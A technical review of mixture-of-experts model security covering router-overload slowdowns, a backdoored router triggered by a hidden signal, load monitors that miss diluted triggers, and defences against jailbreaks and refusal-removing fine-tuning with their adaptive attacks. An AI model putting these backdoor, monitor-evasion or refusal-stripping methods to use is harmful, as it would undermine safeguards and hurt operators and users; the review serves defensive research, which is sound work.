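Operators of large MoE models usually spread the experts over several GPUs. In each layer, the server sends every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and adds up the results. The next layer can't start until the slowest GPU has finished.

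Suppose eight experts sit on four devices, two on each, and a batch has 1,024 tokens that use one expert each. An even split gives each device 256 tokens. If 640 tokens go to one device and 128 to each of the others, the busy device takes 2.5 times as long as it would with an even split, and the other three sit idle for 80 per cent of that time. The total work hasn't changed, but every request in the batch waits, including those whose tokens never went to the busy device. Requests in later batches then queue.

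Load can also become uneven without an attack. In a post about large-scale serving, vLLM's developers note that real workloads can leave some devices idle while others process large batches of tokens.

### Overloading a router that nobody has altered

Training encourages the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, but nothing enforces this once the model is in use. Text unlike the training data can send almost all its tokens to the same few experts. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) caused this imbalance deliberately in unmodified models, using only prompts.

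The worst possible overload depends on how the operator arranges the experts. If each token uses k experts and each of D devices holds m experts per layer, the busiest device can receive at most

min(k, m) · D / k

times its fair share. For Mixtral on eight devices, this is 1 × 8 / 2 = 4. The table compares the worst case with measurements on eight GPUs. The slowdowns are multiples of the time with ordinary traffic, and the time to first token is how long a user waits for a reply to begin.

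| Model | Worst-case overload | Expert computation, all attack prompts | Time to first token, half attack prompts | Time to first token, all attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 2.68 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.89 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 1.46 | 1.08 | 1.20 |

The slowdowns are well below the worst case because the attacker can't choose which experts to overload, and the overloaded experts often sit on different devices. Part of the latency also comes from attention and other work that doesn't depend on the experts.

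Spreading a model over more devices makes the problem worse. When every prompt was an attack prompt, the slowdown in Qwen3-30B-A3B's time to first token rose from 1.22x on eight GPUs to 2.15x on 32. Huang and colleagues advise operators to limit how widely they spread the experts until servers balance load better, though this reduces efficiency somewhat.

The figures for batches with half attack prompts better indicate how much an attack would slow other customers in the same batch, since a batch containing only attack prompts has no other customers. These slowdowns ranged from 7 to 65 per cent across all 13 models on eight GPUs. Supplying half the traffic of a large service would be expensive and conspicuous.

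Huang and colleagues estimate how often such delays would break a promise that 99 per cent of replies begin within a set time. If waiting times follow a log-normal distribution, the share that still meet the promise is

P = Φ(2.33 − ln r / σ)

where r is the slowdown, σ measures how much waiting times vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Mixtral's slowdown of 2.48 and a σ of 0.74, taken from a record of real traffic, P is 86.4 per cent. But this applies the all-attack slowdown to every customer. With the half-attack figure of 1.61, the same formula gives about 95 per cent.

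The researchers also sent a small number of prompts to eight commercially hosted models. Depending on the model, the first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive for attack prompts as for ordinary ones. Some of these slowdowns are much larger than in the controlled tests. For gpt-oss-20b, the slowdown was at least 2.4 times on the hosted service, compared with 1.2 times on eight GPUs. The provider may arrange its devices differently, or its server may handle unusual prompts slowly for reasons unrelated to routing. Sending the same prompts to a hosted dense model would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

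### Can rebalancing or filtering prevent the overload?

A server can move experts between devices to even out the load. Huang and colleagues tested a standard load balancer after it was exposed to ordinary traffic only, and again after it was exposed to a mix of ordinary and attack traffic. They compared it with a placement designed to keep the most easily overloaded experts apart. The table converts their scores into the busiest device's load as a multiple of its fair share, averaged over layers.

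| Model and number of devices | Balancer, ordinary traffic seen | Balancer, attack traffic also seen | Placement designed against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The standard balancer helped little, even after exposure to the attack. The special placement worked well for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight experts per token, giving more ways to divide the load. Llama-4-Scout uses only one routed expert per token. If every token is routed to the same expert, moving that expert to another device only moves the overload there.

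A server could keep several copies of an expert and divide that expert's tokens among them. However, operators usually copy the experts that are busy on ordinary traffic, and Huang and colleagues found that attack prompts can overload others. LMSYS reports that dividing tokens better among copies raised throughput by 0.8 to 7.3 per cent on ordinary test questions, but it didn't test attack traffic. Moving experts during service can itself delay replies, according to vLLM's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB)*.

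Another defence is to filter prompts by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because program code also has low perplexity. In their own measurements, though, code scored well above the attack prompts. At 2,048 tokens, average perplexity was 1.08 for attack prompts, 4.0 for code and 10.4 for ordinary text. Individual code files could still score close to the attack prompts, so these averages don't show how many false alarms a filter would raise. Huang and colleagues also object that the filter needs a second language model, which delays every request. A simpler test of predictability, such as how well the text compresses, might avoid most of that delay.

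### A router altered before release

A malicious publisher can build the overload into a checkpoint. In the attack studied by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, the publisher changes only the router's weights. Ordinary text still spreads across the devices, but text containing a private signal goes mostly to experts on one device. (This is a different group from the one behind *RASET*.)

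In three models, 92.3 to 95.6 per cent of expert selections for text with the signal went to the chosen experts. With Mixtral running on four GPUs, the 99th-percentile time to first token, which only the slowest 1 per cent of requests exceed, was 1.43 times as long as with ordinary traffic, and throughput fell by 14 per cent. The busy device had almost 3.8 times its fair share of expert work. The delay increased by much less, presumably because expert computation accounted for only part of the waiting time.

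The publisher also has to know how the recipient will place the experts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues assume a fixed, known placement and exclude servers that move experts around. vLLM's load balancer would break that assumption, but operators have to enable it explicitly.

Altering the routers made the models somewhat worse on ordinary text. Perplexity on a set of web pages rose by 34 per cent in Mixtral, 19 per cent in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat and 3 per cent in OLMoE. Accuracy on two multiple-choice tests barely changed in Mixtral but fell by almost 4 points on each in the Qwen model. A recipient who compared the checkpoint with the original on ordinary text might therefore notice a problem, at least with Mixtral and the Qwen model.

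With the signal present, Mixtral sent nearly everything to two experts per layer but still scored 73.6 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 73.8 per cent for the original model. This fits the suspicion that Mixtral's experts are very similar. The Qwen model's score fell from 67.3 to 59.7 per cent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't test refusals, so we don't know whether the models' safety training survived the rerouting equally well.

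### What an operator can monitor

The most direct warning sign is the load on each device. For each group of 24 prompts, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues divided the busiest device's load by the average load and raised an alarm when the result exceeded 1.3. This score averaged 1.04 for ordinary traffic and 3.78 when every prompt contained the signal. In mixed traffic, the monitor detected the attack when at least 20 per cent of prompts contained the signal, but missed it at 10 per cent, where the score was 1.21.

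The alarm missed the signal because it averages over many prompts. The target device received 23.4 per cent of selections from ordinary prompts and 94.5 per cent from prompts with the signal. If one prompt in ten has the signal, the device receives 30.5 per cent overall, or 1.22 times its fair share. Scoring each long prompt separately would avoid this dilution, but single prompts vary more, so the alarm would need a higher threshold. Traffic with so few signals also does less harm, because it overloads the busiest device by only about a fifth.

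False alarms could be a bigger problem. According to vLLM, expert use can be highly skewed in practice, so a threshold that suits one test set may trigger constant alarms on a real service. An operator would need to set the threshold using the service's own traffic.

Recording load per expert is also useful, because device totals can look normal when two experts on different devices are overloaded. When its load balancer is on, vLLM collects load statistics at every step. It can also log the average number of tokens per expert divided by the maximum, but this logging is off by default. In the capacity example, that ratio would be 128 / 200 = 0.64.

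Operators with a trusted copy of the original model can compare the router weights. Comparing routes on ordinary text would reveal much less, since the altered Mixtral sent 23.4 per cent of selections to the target experts and the original sent 24.5 per cent. Safety training and other legitimate fine-tuning also change routers, so a changed router isn't proof of tampering. A supposedly improved model in which only the routers have changed is more suspicious, but an attacker could disguise the change by making harmless edits to other weights.

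If only the routers were changed, copying back the original ones restores the original model exactly. For cases where no trusted copy is available, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested retraining the routers on ordinary text with a load-balancing loss. When the signal was present, this cut the share of selections going to the target experts from 94.5 to 24.3 per cent. Perplexity on ordinary text improved only from 12.20 to 11.15, compared with 9.10 for the original model, so the repair removed the overload but not all of the damage.

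Servers with a capacity limit should also count dropped tokens for each expert and each request. A sudden rise for one expert could mean an attack or an unusual batch. Rerunning an affected request alone would show whether the other requests had changed its answer. On a server that isn't supposed to drop tokens, any count above zero means there is a configuration error.

Tests before release need to use the batch sizes and capacity limits of the real service. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in image models that appears under heavy load but not in small test batches. An auditor who checks one prompt at a time would never exceed an expert's capacity, and so would never see what the model does with the excess tokens. Recipients of a model should also choose the capacity settings themselves, since the publisher of a tampered checkpoint may supply settings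 that help the attack.

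## Which defences have been tried, and how well do they hold?

Verifying where a checkpoint came from can expose some backdoors, and monitoring a server can reveal an overload, but neither makes a model's refusals harder to remove. Four research groups have tried to do that through training. SafeMoE keeps harmful requests on the routes they took in the safety-trained model. RASA retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks tend to reach, SEAL puts refusal training into shared experts, and MESA spreads it across more of the routed experts.

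### Keeping harmful requests on their old routes

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them. If some examples are harmful, the copy can stop refusing harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues designed SafeMoE to defend against this (*Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, 2025).

Their explanation for the loss is routing drift, a change, after further training, in which experts the router selects for the same input. They measure it at the last token of a harmful request:

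drift = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the router assigns to expert i in the safety-trained model, and qᵢ is the corresponding probability in the fine-tuned model. The sum over all the experts in a layer is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

In the example from the first section, experts A to D had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Suppose fine-tuning lowers A's score to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged. A's probability falls from 0.61 to 0.24, the router now picks B and C instead of A and B, and the drift is 0.31. If A was the expert that pushed the model towards refusing, the model may now answer.

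Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models and found that drift and the share of harmful replies rose together. Both also rose, though by less, when the training data was an ordinary instruction dataset. The strong correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the harm, because almost anything that changes steadily during fine-tuning would correlate with the loss of refusals.

SafeMoE adds a drift penalty to the ordinary training loss:

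L = L(task) + average of KL(softmax(s / τ) ‖ softmax(s′ / τ))

The average runs over a set of harmful requests and the model's layers, and s and s′ are the router's scores before and during fine-tuning. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates the penalty on the top experts. In the safety-trained model, A has a probability of 0.61 when τ is 1 and 0.84 when τ is 0.5.

The method needs only 100 harmful requests. It doesn't need replies to them because the penalty depends only on routing. The provider records the original routing once, then applies the penalty at intervals (by default, once per pass through the customer's data). This added 17 seconds, or 2.1 per cent, to a fine-tuning run of about 13 minutes.

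The table shows how often a classifier judged replies to harmful requests unsafe. The customer's data mixed dialogue summaries with a minority of harmful examples for the first three models, and was entirely harmful for the other five.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the best rival defence | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 3% | 49% | 11% | 0% |
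| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | not tested | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | not tested | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | not tested | 2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7% | 79% | not tested | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | not tested | 8% |

SafeMoE barely reduced performance on the customers' tasks. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summarising with SafeMoE and 49.3 without it. The weakest safety result was for OLMoE fine-tuned to write database queries, where 17 per cent of replies were still unsafe, down from 64 per cent. Mixtral-8x22B, with 141 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of the four defence studies.

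### Does SafeMoE work by protecting the routing?

In most of these experiments, fine-tuning changed neither the router nor the experts. Kim and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, and attached those matrices only to the attention layers. Routing drifted because the attention layers passed different representations to the routers. The experts that had learned to refuse were unchanged, so sending harmful requests back to them had a good chance of working.

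SafeMoE's penalty could also act only through attention. To restore the original routing, training had to move the representation of a harmful request back towards what it had been, which may have restored a refusal signal that attention carries. SafeMoE would then work even if the choice of experts mattered little. Researchers could test this by taking a model that has lost its refusals and forcing harmful requests onto the original routes, with no further training. If the refusals came back, the routing itself would be responsible.

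In one experiment, full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, made 58 per cent of OLMoE's replies unsafe, and SafeMoE cut this to 2 per cent. Kim and colleagues take this to confirm that routing plays a central role. But the penalty's gradient now also reached attention and the earlier experts, so the same doubt applies.

*RASET* reports a harder test of SafeMoE, against an attack that weakens refusals by retraining a few experts without changing the router's weights. On their strictest measure, Zhang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 61.2 per cent without a defence and 46.2 per cent with SafeMoE, so about three quarters of the successes remained. The rate fell by between 10 and 18 percentage points in each of the three results that make up the average.

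SafeMoE penalises drift in routing, so it does not prevent retraining from changing an expert's output if the router still selects that expert. The defence probably had some effect here because the retrained experts altered the representations that reached later routers, which shifted the routing a little.

The test is somewhat unfair to SafeMoE as a product, because a customer who can only upload examples doesn't normally choose which experts the provider trains. However, Kim and colleagues didn't test a customer who knew about the penalty and chose examples to get around it, which is the attack a fine-tuning service should worry about.

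SafeMoE is also meant only to preserve a model's refusals, not to improve them. If a jailbreak already worked on the original model, keeping that model's routing keeps the weakness too. When Liang and colleagues tried SafeMoE as a defence against jailbreaks, it barely helped. Harmlessness in OLMoE rose from 0.47 to 0.53 on disguised text, from 0.10 to 0.18 on nested fiction and from 0.24 to 0.30 on persuasion.

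### Retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

Because the routing-restoration test suggested that full fine-tuning works partly by rerouting jailbreaks, RASA trains the experts and the router separately.

In each round, Liang and colleagues use pairs of prompts, each made up of a request the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that succeeds. They discard any pair that no longer fits. They rank the experts by the score Δ described earlier, which is higher for experts that the jailbreaks activate more, and select roughly the top 10 to 15 per cent. They then train the selected experts to produce refusals in varied wording, keeping the router and all the other experts frozen.

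They then freeze the experts and train the router to reduce

L(router) = average over layers of KL(p̄(refused) ‖ p̄(jailbreak))

where p̄ is the router's average probabilities over a batch of prompts. This is the same kind of penalty as SafeMoE's, but it compares two versions of a request in one model instead of one request in two models. It is also looser, because it compares averages. If one jailbreak used only expert A, another used only expert B, and the refused originals split evenly between the two, the penalty would be zero although neither jailbreak followed the usual route.

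The default is three rounds. On four H100 processors, selecting the experts took about 20 minutes for OLMoE, and each round took about 4 minutes. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, selection took about an hour and a half and each round about 9 minutes. The training data came from a standard set of harmful requests, with 100 held back for testing.

When the training data covered all three kinds of jailbreak, harmlessness reached 0.98 to 1.00 in OLMoE, 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and at least 0.97 in Mixtral-8x7B. On a separate set of harmful requests, OLMoE scored 0.99 on disguised text, 0.97 on nested fiction and 0.87 on persuasion. A second judge model gave slightly lower scores on the original test, between 0.93 and 0.96, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge.

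Most of the gain came from the expert step. In OLMoE, omitting the router step lowered harmlessness by at most 0.12 on the kind of jailbreak used in training. Omitting the expert step lowered it to 0.18 on disguised text and 0.08 on nested fiction, which is worse than the untrained model.

RASA makes models somewhat less helpful. Qwen3-30B-A3B originally refused 5 per cent of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. After RASA it refused between 9 and 24 per cent, depending on the training data. The version trained on all three kinds of jailbreak refused the most, so the near-perfect harmlessness scores come with nearly five times as many wrong refusals. Full fine-tuning caused far more wrong refusals than RASA, as an earlier section described. RASA left scores on general tests roughly unchanged.

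### Did RASA find the right experts?

Liang and colleagues ran two causal tests on OLMoE. In the necessity test, they restored the original weights of the selected experts in the RASA model, and harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. In the sufficiency test, they copied the retrained experts into the original model, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

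The random control in the necessity test is weaker than it looks, because RASA leaves most experts unchanged and restoring their original weights does nothing. By the paper's count, RASA retrained 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, so only about a quarter of a random sample would have changed. The comparison shows that undoing the training undoes its effect, but not that training these experts was necessary.

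The sufficiency test is more informative, because it shows that retrained experts can produce refusals with the original router and attention. But other experts might have worked equally well. When Liang and colleagues trained random experts the same way, harmlessness was about as high as with RASA on the kind of jailbreak used in training, and often much higher on other kinds. For instance, a copy of OLMoE trained on disguised text scored 0.96 for harmlessness on nested fiction when random experts were trained, and 0.18 when the selected ones were.

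Choosing experts at random had much worse side effects. The rate of wrong refusals was 22 to 72 percentage points higher than with RASA, and OLMoE's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by up to 31 points. The case for RASA's selection is therefore that it limits these side effects.

Liang and colleagues argue that the random version only appears safe, because it works by disturbing the routing. They may be right, but they don't report the restoration test for that version, only for the original, fully fine-tuned and RASA models. A simpler explanation is that a model that refuses most requests will also refuse most jailbreaks, whichever experts learned to refuse.

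In OLMoE, between 86 and 96 per cent of the experts that RASA retrained were in the first four layers. Those layers contain 256 experts, so RASA must have retrained at least 79 per cent of them. The method might be better described as retraining the early layers than as finding a few dangerous experts. When the scores were averaged over all the training batches, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly across the model's 16 layers. The early layers stood out only because their scores varied so much from batch to batch.

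A useful comparison would be to retrain the same number of experts in later layers, or every expert in the first four. If retraining every expert in the first four layers made the model just as harmless with no more wrong refusals, developers could skip the selection step.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the defence?

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it, so adaptive tests matter more than the main results. Liang and colleagues built a white-box attack to route harmful requests away from the experts that RASA retrained. On OLMoE, its success rate was 85 per cent against the original model, 60 per cent after full fine-tuning and 12 per cent after RASA.

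This is good evidence that RASA's refusals don't depend on a route that is easy to avoid. The low figure could be due to the router step, which pulls jailbreaks towards the routes of refused requests, or to the retrained experts being so common in the early layers that an attack can hardly avoid them. Liang and colleagues tried only one search method on one small model, and acknowledge that other adaptive attacks might do better.

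Jailbreaks spread over several turns were harder to defend against. On a fixed set of such jailbreaks written by people, a version of RASA trained on multi-turn conversations raised harmlessness from 0.18 to 0.68 in OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers then tested OLMoE against a system of cooperating AI agents that adapts its attack to the model's replies. The original model scored zero for harmlessness, and the model with ordinary RASA scored 0.20.

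A version of RASA for adaptive conversations scores experts on the whole dialogue at the point where the harmful intent becomes clear. It reached 0.45 to 0.55, so about half of these attacks still succeeded, and the attacker needs only to send text. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the failures come from routes around the retrained experts or from experts that didn't learn enough. They could find out by forcing the failed conversations through the retrained experts and checking whether the model then refuses.

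### Training the experts that always run

SEAL avoids relying on the router by modifying only the shared experts, which run regardless of which other experts the router chooses. Meng and colleagues attach LoRA matrices to them, freeze everything else and train on 41,251 pairs of replies, each with a safer and a less safe answer to the same request.

The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the loss is

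L = −log σ(β · (a − b))

where a is how much the log-probability of the safer reply has risen since training began, b is the same for the less safe reply, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start a and b are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the safer reply's log-probability by 5 and lowers the other's by 5, the loss falls to 0.31. Only the shared experts can change, so they have to learn the preference themselves.

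The trained matrices make up 0.06 to 0.25 per cent of each model's parameters. The table gives the ASR before and after SEAL for plain harmful requests, for jailbreaks, and for plain requests after an attacker had fine-tuned the model on harmful examples.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
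| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

SEAL works well on plain requests, but between a quarter and more than half of jailbreaks still succeed. RASA's reported results are far better, but it was trained on the kinds of jailbreak used to test it, while SEAL was trained on a general preference dataset. When RASA was tested on a kind of jailbreak missing from its training data, Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored below 0.2 for harmlessness.

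With SEAL, the average score on five tests of general ability fell by at most 0.7 points. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, so it isn't clear how much of SEAL's improvement comes from the model refusing more.

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with white-box access who disables neurons linked to refusals. This attacker could target the shared experts, the routed experts or both. Targeting only the routed experts is a simple adaptive attack, since it tries to bypass the defence. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, SEAL reduced this attack's success rate on plain requests from 74.2 to 13.8 per cent. The shared experts evidently compensated for much of what the routed ones had lost.

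However, SEAL made the same attack more successful on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raising its ASR from 5.9 to 13.2 per cent on plain requests and from 38.2 to 49.1 per cent on jailbreaks. This model has one small shared expert per layer, with 512 neurons compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of the model's safety depends on routed experts and that training the shared ones disturbed the routing, but they didn't test this explanation. The result is worrying for SEAL because Qwen3.5 is the newest and largest of the four models, and the only one on which SEAL raised the ASR for plain requests.

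SEAL++, a variant of SEAL, discourages changes to the shared-expert neurons already linked to refusals. It did not consistently outperform SEAL. After malicious fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 13 points lower than SEAL's in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but 10 points higher in GLM-4.7-Flash.

To compare routed with shared experts, Meng and colleagues used the SEAL++ data to train three routed experts per layer of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which have about as many parameters as the shared experts. This reduced the ASR on plain requests from 27.5 to 22.2 per cent, whereas training the shared experts reduced it to 13.1 per cent and training both reduced it to 8.2 per cent. On jailbreaks, however, the ASR was higher after training both (61.8 per cent) than after training the shared experts alone (56.5 per cent).

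The paper's abstract also claims that adding a router-level defence to SEAL cuts the attack success rate to 4.8 per cent, but that figure comes from the same combination, which trained routed experts and didn't harden the router. The paper leaves combinations with SafeMoE and RASA to future work.

### Spreading safety over more experts

MESA takes the opposite approach. Sun and colleagues use the term "safety sparsity" for the concentration of refusals in a few experts, and they try to involve more experts so that losing a few weakens refusals less.

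Sun and colleagues first choose which experts to train for safety. Experts that already handle most safety requests have little room to improve, and rarely used ones are inefficient and risky to train, as an earlier section explained. The team therefore trains the experts in between, which it calls the shoulder.

MESA then fine-tunes those experts and adjusts the router to send them more of the safety data. To decide how far to move each request, it uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. A KL term keeps the result near the original routing. For a single request, and leaving out the limits on each expert's total load, the standard solution has the form

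pᵢ ∝ qᵢ · exp(−cᵢ / ε)

where qᵢ is the original probability of expert i, cᵢ is the cost of using it and ε sets how strongly to hold on to the original routing. Suppose a heavily used expert, a shoulder expert and a rarely used one have original probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with costs of 1, 0 and 2, and ε is 1. The new probabilities are 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. The shoulder expert takes over as the first choice, the heavily used one keeps a large share, and the rarely used one gets even less than before.

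When Sun and colleagues masked either random experts or the five or ten most important for safety, a model trained with MESA kept more of its refusals than the untrained model or one using a defence based on *SAFEX*. An attack on a DeepSeek model's routing succeeded 0 per cent of the time against MESA, 15.38 per cent against the *SAFEX* defence and 22.73 per cent against GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

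The zero success rate may be based on few requests. The slides that report these figures don't include the number, but 15.38 per cent is 2 out of 13 and 22.73 per cent is 5 out of 22. If MESA had been tested on only 20 requests, a true success rate as high as 14 per cent would produce no successes about one time in twenty. It is also unclear from the slides whether the attack was redesigned for MESA. An attacker who knew which shoulder experts MESA had trained could try to avoid them.

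### Which bet is safer?

To compare MESA with SEAL, suppose a model refuses when its experts' combined push towards refusing is at least 6. If two experts contribute 5 each, losing either one stops the refusals. MESA might spread the push across ten experts contributing 1 each, so an attacker would have to remove five. SEAL might instead place all 10 in a shared expert, which rerouting could not reduce, but anyone able to edit the weights would know which expert to target.

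SEAL's own results show some of this drawback. In the original DeepSeekMoE-16B, disabling neurons in the routed experts did more harm than disabling them in the shared experts. After SEAL, disabling neurons in the shared experts did more harm, with an ASR of 21.1 per cent, against 13.8 per cent for the routed experts. The model was much safer overall, but it was now weakest in the part that SEAL had strengthened. This didn't happen in GLM-4.7-Flash, where the routed experts remained the weaker point.

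The reasoning behind SEAL is stronger against an attacker who can only send text, because they may influence the routing but can't switch off a shared expert. The reasoning behind MESA is stronger against an attacker who can mask a limited number of experts. The two defences could be combined, but training shared and routed experts together has produced mixed results, which suggests that the benefits might not simply add up.

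SEAL can't be applied directly to models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Its principle could still apply, because attention, like shared experts, processes every token. In SafeMoE's experiments, small changes to attention were enough to remove most refusals, so changes of a similar size might strengthen them. But the experiments also show that fine-tuning can undo safety training in attention. A developer could test the idea by applying SEAL's training to attention in Qwen3-30B-A3B and then masking experts. MESA and RASA are more developed options for these models.

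### The four defences side by side

| Defence | What it protects | Attacker it assumes | Adaptive testing | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMoE | The router's choices on harmful requests | A customer who uploads harmful data to a fine-tuning service | None by its developers; retraining of chosen experts by Zhang and colleagues mostly succeeded | Mixtral-8x22B, 141 billion parameters |
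| RASA | Selected routed experts, then the router | Someone who can only send prompts | A white-box attack that avoids the retrained experts, on OLMoE only; agents that adapt over several turns | Mixtral-8x7B, 47 billion |
| SEAL | Shared experts | Someone who sends prompts, fine-tunes the model or disables neurons | An attack that leaves the shared experts alone | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 35 billion |
| MESA | Moderately used routed experts and the router | Someone who sends jailbreaks or manipulates the routing | Masking of the experts most important for safety | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion |

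Nobody has tested all four defences on the same model with the same requests, so their headline figures can't be used to rank them. The few direct comparisons come from researchers comparing their own defence with a rival, often on a task the rival wasn't built for. An independent comparison would need at least one model with shared experts, the same training data for each defence, an attack adapted to each defence, and a measure of wrong refusals. Measuring wrong refusals would probably change how the defences compare more than any further jailbreak test would.

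### Why none of them binds someone who holds the weights

SafeMoE adds a penalty during fine-tuning, so it works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning keeps that penalty in place. A provider can ensure this when it controls a customer's fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it themselves can delete the penalty from the training code.

The other three methods use gradient descent to adjust the model's weights in favour of refusals, so further training on different examples can reverse their effect. None of them removes what the model knows about a harmful subject, so an attacker only has to change how it responds. SEAL gave little protection against malicious fine-tuning. The ASR afterwards was between 47.1 and 86.5 per cent, which is lower than without SEAL in every model but far above the 1.1 to 15.6 per cent before the attack.

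An attacker may not need to retrain a model to avoid these defences. SEAL's developers distribute it as a separate file of 75 to 135 megabytes that users merge into the original model, so an attacker can leave it out. If a developer applies RASA or MESA to an open-weight model after release, the earlier version may still be available.

A defence could still be worthwhile if it made the attack take much more effort. Meng and colleagues estimate that SEAL++ multiplies the effort needed to disable refusals in DeepSeekMoE-16B by at least 4.3. They divide the attack success rate without the defence, 73.7 per cent, by the rate with it, 17.3 per cent, when the attacker makes the same effort in both cases. But this ratio measures how much the success rate falls, not how much more effort the attacker would need to restore it. If disabling a few more neurons brought the rate back up to 73.7 per cent,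 the true factor would be barely above 1.

To measure how much extra effort a defence demands of an attacker, researchers would have to strengthen the attack until the defended model was as harmful as the undefended one, then compare how many neurons were disabled or how many fine-tuning examples were used. They should also let the attacker choose which weights to train, because *RASET* shows how much that choice can matter.

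## Which of these weaknesses matter for deployed models?

Attacks on experts may matter less for open-weight MoE models than their success rates suggest. Someone who downloads such a model can mask its experts, disable neurons inside them or retrain a few of them, but can remove refusals more simply by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Fine-tuning also works on dense models and requires no knowledge of routing.

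How much each weakness matters depends on whether a customer can only send prompts, a company installs someone else's checkpoint, or customers share a server. Most of the evidence for these settings comes from controlled experiments. Three findings come closest to ordinary use. Huang and colleagues measured slower replies from eight hosted models, Fei and colleagues attacked six hosted services, and earlier researchers found a language model among public checkpoints that was probably backdoored.

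### What do attacks on experts add to ordinary fine-tuning?

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the safeguards a company adds when deploying a model are "largely absent" for open-weight models. That leaves the model's own refusals as the main barrier, and fine-tuning removes most of them. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful examples, two thirds of its replies were unsafe. Masking 12 experts in the same model left about three quarters of its refusals in place. The tests differ, but these figures don't suggest that masking gives someone who downloads the model much beyond what fine-tuning does.

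More selective changes to experts weaken refusals further than masking does, and some require no training. This matters if it lets people who lack the hardware or data for fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals. Probably few people could make these changes but not fine-tune with LoRA, which already takes few resources. Once someone publishes a copy of the model without refusals, others can use that copy instead of attacking the model themselves.

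Compromised serving code is a separate concern, because the attacker doesn't own the model. An intruder could make some experts unavailable while the model runs, and the weights file would still match its checksum. They could also replace the whole model or rewrite customers' prompts, so the MoE design only gives them a subtler way to do harm they could already do. An operator could look for such a change by regularly running fixed prompts and comparing the output probabilities with those of a clean installation.

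The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't help much in assessing tampered checkpoints. Someone who plants a backdoor wants another company to run the altered model without noticing, not to get harmful answers from their own copy. The risk therefore depends on how easily that company could find the change.

### Can an operator weaken refusals by accident?

A customer of a hosted service can't mask experts, and text aimed at the router added only about five percentage points to an existing jailbreak's success rate. The operator's settings may matter more. In vLLM, a one-line change makes every token use fewer experts than the model was trained with. This speeds up replies, and operators usually check whether the model is still accurate.

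*SafeStart* also checks refusals in nine models. For the seven models in the main test, the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 472 harmful requests under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The reduced setting keeps about two thirds of the usual experts for each token.

| Model | Rescales weights over the chosen experts | ASR, all usual experts | ASR, about two thirds | Change in points |
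|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat | No | 46.6% | 65.0% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | 33.7% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | 50.2% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | 42.5% | +0.8 |
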